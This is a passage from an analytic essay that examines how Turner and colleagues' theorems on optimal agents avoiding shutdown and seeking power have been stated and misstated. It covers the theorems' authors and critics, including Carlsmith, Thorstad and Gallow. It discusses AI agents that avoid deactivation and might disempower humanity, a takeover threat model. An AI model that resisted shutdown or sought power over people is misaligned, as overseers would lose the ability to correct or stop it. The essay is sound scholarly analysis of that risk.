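| The agent can observe the full state of its environment | Kept | Implied by a mention of Markov decision processes | Not mentioned |
| The map has the right structure | Dropped | Partly kept, since the next sentence is about "some" decision processes | Assumed to hold for this game |
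| For the shutdown result, the agent maximises its average reward | Dropped | Dropped | Kept |

Taken literally, the abstract's summary is false. The hallway with unreliable doors is fully observable, yet most arrangements of one set of rewards favour shutdown there. An abstract has little room for conditions, but adding "in some environments" would have made the sentence true.

The phrase "power over the future" also sounds more alarming than what it describes. Turner and Tadepalli explain in the same sentence that an agent can seek such power just by staying alive or keeping its options open. At the end of the abstract, they warn that some training procedures may eventually produce agents that "seek power over humans", but their formal definition of power doesn't refer to humans. They do present the step to real-world danger as speculation, with "may" in the abstract and explicitly in the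 introduction, where they speculate that unaligned agents would take power from humanity.

The researchers who proved the theorems were also among the first to restate them without their conditions, so critics who object to that version are objecting to something the researchers said themselves.

### Carlsmith's answer at Harvard

Carlsmith brought up the theorems near the end of the March 2022 talk, when someone in the audience asked for reasons to believe in instrumental convergence. Carlsmith gave three. The first was that we can go through particular kinds of power, such as energy or technology, and imagine which objectives they would serve. The second was that we can ask whether people's liking for money is a human quirk or something to expect of any agent that wants to influence the world. The third was Turner's theorems, which Carlsmith summarised as showing that a large class of objectives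 gives a system a strong reason to reach states with many more options.

This is more cautious than the 2022 abstract in some ways. "A large class" is a weaker claim than "most", and Carlsmith said that the objectives were defined relative to an environment. Carlsmith's intuition was also conditional on the system ranking final states, which is roughly the situation in the shutdown theorem.

But the theorems don't show that the reason is strong. They count the reward functions that favour an option, without measuring by how much. An agent that values a room at 1.01 and shutdown at 1 counts the same as one that values them at 100 and 1, although the first loses almost nothing by shutting down. Carlsmith also described the formal notion of power as how many options a state allows, but it is an average of how well the agent could do. Turner and colleagues' own counterexample shows that a path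 with more options can be a detour that most agents should skip.

In the talk, Carlsmith presented the theorems as the last of three reasons "you might worry", not as proof that AI would disempower anyone. The talk's estimate of risk doesn't use them. It multiplies the probabilities of six premises (65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent) to get about 5 per cent. If a listener had been relying on the theorems and, after learning their limits, lowered the probability of the premise about the difficulty of alignment from 40 to 30 per cent, the estimate would fall from about 5.1 to 3.9 per cent.

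### Whose fault the missing conditions are

When Carlsmith posted the transcript on the EA Forum, Ofer quoted the summary of Turner's work and objected that the theorems were "limited in ways that were not reasonably explained". A commenter asked Ofer to give specifics instead of "generically casting shade". Ofer then listed the limits, which mainly concern randomness and loops, and said that the paper and some accompanying posts did not explain them. Ofer added that the theorems might still prove something useful.

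The complaint is therefore about Turner and colleagues rather than Carlsmith, and that seems right. Carlsmith was answering a question aloud, and encouraged the audience to look at the work. He couldn't be expected to discover conditions that the researchers hadn't made clear, but he could fairly have been expected to say that the result holds only in some environments. Many people may have read his answer without that condition, because another commenter reported that several AI alignment courses were using the transcript.

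The complaint is partly fair to the paper by Turner and colleagues and fair to a post by Turner that Ofer also pointed to. In the paper, they warned that their conditions rarely hold in random environments and that agents may pass through states where they would not settle, but these warnings are hard to use without mastering the formal definitions. In the post, Turner wrote that not all environments have the right symmetries, but that "most ones we think about seem to". This is worded as an impression, but it is misleading, because Pac-Man is a familiar example and a ghost that moves at random is enough to break the condition.

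### Thorstad and the claim nobody made

Thorstad asks whether the theorems establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. They don't, but Turner and colleagues never claimed they did. They deny having proved even the weaker claim that superintelligent agents will seek power. In one draft they mention agents that "go on to disempower humanity", but only in a paragraph on the paper's possible social effects, where they worry that their theory could somehow help future researchers build such agents.

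Thorstad describes Turner and colleagues' project more ambitiously than they do. He writes that theorists have offered theorems "aiming to formally prove that artificial agents will be power-seeking", because informal arguments had failed to persuade people. In their early draft, Turner and colleagues said they aimed to show that "optimal policies tend to seek power". Thorstad's description leaves out that the agents are optimal and that the result is a tendency. He also cites the paper among presentations of the argument from power-seeking, which ends in existential catastrophe. Turner and colleagues hoped to help explain that risk, but they didn't argue for the whole conclusion.

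Even so, Thorstad is criticizing Turner and colleagues' own words: the sentence about deactivation and the conjecture about resources. It is reasonable to ask how much their mathematics supports either. He answers that it gives little support to claims about people losing power, which largely agrees with their admission that they don't understand the connection. His objection is strongest against the deactivation sentence, because they stated it without the hedges they used elsewhere.

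The critique also counts against anyone who uses the theorems to fill a gap in the argument for catastrophe. But Carlsmith's version of that argument, which Thorstad treats as the leading one, relies mainly on an informal case. Thorstad therefore has to answer that case too, which he tries to do separately.

### The other critics

Gallow and Sharadin mainly criticize Bostrom. He published his account of convergence years before Turner and colleagues proved their theorems, so he can't have exaggerated their results. If Gallow and Sharadin are right, the thesis that the theorems were meant to make precise is weaker, but the theorems still hold. This doesn't settle whether Gallow describes Bostrom's position accurately.

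Tarsney's complaint that the theorems rest on substantial assumptions does apply to Turner and colleagues. In the early draft, they write that their measure of how often an action is optimal "formalizes the intuition behind" Bostrom's thesis. That thesis covers a wide range of situations, while their results cover maps that meet particular conditions. The mathematics is not at fault, since they stated those conditions, but they invited the comparison with Bostrom themselves.

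Belrose and Pope criticize people who infer from a count of possible goals that AI systems are likely to scheme. Turner and colleagues don't mention scheming in the passage where they reason from a lack of information, and they qualify that reasoning almost immediately. The criticism therefore applies more strongly to people who treat the count as a forecast than to the paper. Ngo, by contrast, challenged Turner directly over his choice to study optimal policies, and Turner later conceded the point.

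## Errors and overstatements in the critiques

Critics who accuse others of overstating their results should describe those results accurately and not overstate their own. Gallow and Thorstad both make mistakes besides Thorstad's reading of Shutdown Avoidance, the overly strong premise he asks Carlsmith to defend, and his test of GPT-4o, an old model by 2026. Most of these other mistakes do little damage to their arguments. The main exception is Gallow's overall verdict on the convergence thesis, which is stronger than his results support.

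### Catastrophe as "the default outcome"

In the abstract of *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow writes that Bostrom "contends" that convergence gives us reason to think existential catastrophe is "the default outcome" of creating a superintelligence. Gallow kept this sentence in the journal version. But in the first footnote, he says that Bostrom never explicitly formulates a careful argument for this conclusion, and that Bostrom writes only that we can begin to see "the outlines of an argument for fearing" it. Gallow adds that most of Bostrom's claims are "hedged and flagged as speculative".

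Gallow's footnote is more accurate than the abstract. Bostrom's chapter title is a question, "Is the default outcome doom?", and he has also called catastrophe "a plausible default outcome". Popular accounts have gone further than Gallow. The magazine Quillette (2024), for example, lists the sixth step in Bostrom's reasoning as "The default outcome is (very likely) doom".

How much Gallow and Bostrom disagree depends on how confident Bostrom was, though Gallow's calculations do not. Gallow concludes that the biases he found "may give us reasons to worry" but do not on their own make catastrophe the default outcome. Someone who claims only to see the outlines of an argument for fearing catastrophe could accept nearly all of this.

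Gallow makes a plainer mistake about Carlsmith. He says Carlsmith concludes that the disempowerment of humanity is "the default outcome of creating a superintelligent agent". But Carlsmith's original figures imply only about a 10 per cent chance of disempowerment (0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40), even if people can build the systems in question and have strong incentives to do so. Carlsmith does expect power-seeking "by default", but only from systems that already plan in pursuit of problematic objectives, and not all power-seeking succeeds. Gallow's case against Bostrom doesn't rely on this mistake.

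### Power and the number of options

Gallow also says that some writers define power as "having more available options", and cites Turner and colleagues as an example. Carlsmith made the same mistake when answering the question at Harvard. Turner and colleagues define formal power by how well an agent could do on average, and then prove its link to options. That link would need no proof if power meant having options.

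The misreading is easy to make because their abstract describes agents that seek power "by keeping a range of options available". But it affects Gallow's objection that having more options can be a burden, since choosing takes longer and other people may become resentful. Formal power already accounts for resentment if the model of the environment includes its effects.

Suppose one agent can choose between two rooms and always gets into the one it picks. A second agent can choose among three, but half the time neighbours stop it and leave it in a yard forever. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the second agent has less formal power than the first (5/8 versus 2/3), even though it has more options.

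Formal power does not account for the time it takes to choose, because the agents in the model find the best policy without any effort. Gallow's objection therefore succeeds against the idealised agent, but not against the definition he attributes to Turner and colleagues. His main results are unaffected, because they concern what a random agent would choose and don't use any definition of power.

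### "Mostly false"

Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains some grains of truth but is "mostly false". His reason is that, for most of the means on Bostrom's list, "there are decisions" where an agent with randomly chosen desires has at most an even chance of pursuing them.

Bostrom claimed only that these means help in "a wide range of situations", so a few exceptions don't refute his claim. Gallow quotes Bostrom's wording in full, but omits the phrase about situations when he restates the thesis as a claim about what it will likely be rational for Sia, his imagined superintelligence, to pursue.

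Other critics drop Bostrom's qualification about goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) says the thesis is that power, resources and so on will help an agent achieve "any" goal. Gallow's example of an agent that wants only to deliver milk as soon as possible would refute that version, but not Bostrom's. The paper's main objection, that language models get most of their values from human texts and needn't have one overriding goal, doesn't depend on this exaggeration.

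Gallow avoids the corresponding mistake about desires. He says that finding some desires that favour a given act does not count against the thesis, because the thesis is about what is likely. The same reasoning applies to decisions. To show that the thesis is mostly false, he would need to show that convergence fails in most of the situations a superintelligence would face, but he says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to those situations.

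Gallow's test is also too easy to fail. Under his assumptions, no act in a one-off decision has more than a 50 per cent chance of being the best. So for any means, there are decisions in which Sia is no more likely to pursue it than not. This includes keeping its desires, which Gallow counts among the grains of truth. For example, if people will switch Sia off unless it accepts new desires, it is equally likely to prefer accepting them or being switched off.

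Gallow also states his positive findings loosely. He says he has identified three ways to predict Sia's choices with "better than even odds". If that means better than 50 per cent, it is wrong about the bias toward leaving less to chance, since the favoured act in his own illustration has only about a 38 per cent chance of being chosen. He probably means better than an equal share, the threshold he sets at the beginning, which would be 33 per cent for three acts.

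Gallow's results support the more modest claim that random desires, as he models them, don't produce a general bias toward most of the means on Bostrom's list. Anyone who expects such a bias has to say more about the agent's goals or its situation. This leaves the thesis without the general support Bostrom wanted, but doesn't show that it is mostly false. Overstating the verdict matters because readers are likely to remember and repeat it.

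### States that lead only to themselves

In his 2026 paper, Thorstad explains the shutdown result by saying that agents "will tend to avoid 1-cycles", which he defines as states that can only lead to themselves. Turner and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any state where the agent can stay, and they call a state it cannot leave a terminal state. For example, a robot that pauses in the middle of a room is in a 1-cycle, but it can still leave.

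Thorstad's summary is wrong on either definition. Suppose an agent must choose between two paths, one leading to five terminal states and the other to a single terminal state. If the six states all have different rewards, a patient agent goes to the one with the highest reward, which is among the five in five-sixths of the possible ways to assign those rewards. The agent tends to avoid any particular state that leads only to itself, but it always ends up in one, so it can't be avoiding such states in general.

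Turner and colleagues write in their abstract that most reward functions favour moving towards "larger sets of potential terminal states", which is what the theorem implies. Thorstad quotes their explanation of why agents avoid shutdown, but he uses an ellipsis to cut part of it, including the statement that these agents "tend to end up in other 1-cycles". In a footnote, he says he left out the underlying result to keep the mathematics manageable, and that their meaning is still "adequately rendered".

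The correct version would have strengthened Thorstad's argument. He built Dreamland, a network of harmless states, to show that designers could make a safe region attractive. If agents move toward larger sets of terminal states, he didn't need a network that the agent can move around in. Five separate ways of being permanently switched off would attract a patient agent more often than a single room would.

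#### The discount rate

Thorstad makes a second mathematical mistake in the same passage. He reproduces a map from the 2021 paper in which an agent can shut down, enter a left room or enter a right room. He concludes that going left is optimal at least as often as shutting down for most reward functions, "for any discount rate". The theorem he uses doesn't apply to that choice, because the agent has to spend a turn in the room's entrance. Turner and colleagues prove the shutdown result only for agents that maximise their average reward.

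A simple case shows that the stronger claim is false. Suppose one of the map's eight states gives a reward of −1 and the others give 0.

| Where the −1 is | Is shutting down optimal? | Is going left optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | No | Yes |
| The entrance to the left room | Yes | No |
| The only state in the left room where the agent can stay | Yes | No |
| Any of the other five states | Yes | Yes |

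An agent that goes left must pass through the entrance and eventually visit the state where it can stay, so it can incur the −1 in either of two states. An agent that shuts down can incur it in only one. Shutting down is therefore better for two placements of the −1 and worse for one, at every discount rate between 0 and 1.

This mistake also weakens Thorstad's own critique. He takes the theorem to cover impatient agents, so he misses the objection that its shutdown result depends on extreme patience. His other objections don't rely on the stronger claim.

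#### The wrong Turner

Thorstad lists three follow-ups to the 2021 theorems. Two are papers, one by Turner and Tadepalli and one by Krakovna and Kramár. The third, "Turner and Schneider 2020", is "Could you merge with AI?", a handbook chapter by Cody Turner and Susan Schneider about the singularity and brain enhancement. Thorstad does not include it in the list of theorems at the start of his 2024 paper, so he probably confused the two Turners later. The error doesn't affect his argument, but it leaves only two of the "several follow-up theorems" he mentions.

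Thorstad also describes the 2021 result as one of the most recent power-seeking theorems, in the same sentence that cites follow-ups from 2022 and 2023. This matters slightly more, because he suggests that many of his remarks should carry over to the later work. He complains, for example, that the 2021 model leaves out training, but Krakovna and Kramár include it in theirs, so he needs a separate argument against them, which he gives in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*.

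### How others retell the critiques

Tarsney describes Gallow's and Thorstad's arguments as "primarily negative", because they question the support for convergent power-seeking without claiming to refute it. This fits Thorstad, who concludes that the leading arguments do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Gallow does call the thesis mostly false, but Tarsney's description fits his results better than that verdict does.

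Thorstad overstates Gallow's result when he writes that Gallow's three conditions on desires "severely restrict the number of instrumentally convergent goals". Gallow found three general biases, but he didn't show that few others exist in the decisions a real system would face. In the fence example, an agent that meets Gallow's conditions gathers resources about 70 per cent of the time.

Other academic writers are more careful. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite Gallow only for doubts about "some of the traditional" convergence arguments, and say that their exact force is still under investigation. They add, as their own reason for caution, that a state can seek power without wiping out all its competitors, perhaps because it cares at least a little about people elsewhere. *The Veto Variable*, which defends concern about shutdown, also describes Gallow fairly, as finding that random desires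 produce "only biases, not guarantees".

Machine Brief's *Debunking AI's Quest for Power*, a news summary that appears to be about Thorstad's 2026 paper, clearly exaggerates by calling instrumental convergence a "myth" in its headline. The article itself begins with the milder complaint that the thesis lacks evidence. Thorstad argues that the usual defences don't establish a strong version of the thesis. Even if he is right, a weaker version could be true, and a better argument could establish the strong one. An AI-generated summary on the website PulseAugur is more accurate, reporting only that existing defences "do not sufficiently support" the argument for power-seeking AI.

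Turner has qualified the theorems rather than withdrawn them, though his criticisms of his own work could easily give the impression that he has withdrawn them. Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results* reproduces a revised text of the 2021 paper with a new footnote about the assumption that reward functions describe a trained agent's goals. According to the footnote, the assumption is roughly true in some cases, such as a chess program rewarded for winning, but not in others.

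Turner also still relies on the 2022 theorem. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, he cites it as showing that convergence depends on how a system turns its motivations into plans, and he argues that nobody can predict convergence without knowing what kind of system it is. For example, an honest system with an imperfect safety filter might reject a dangerous plan that was likely to succeed and keep looking for a safe one, while a different system might go ahead with the dangerous plan.
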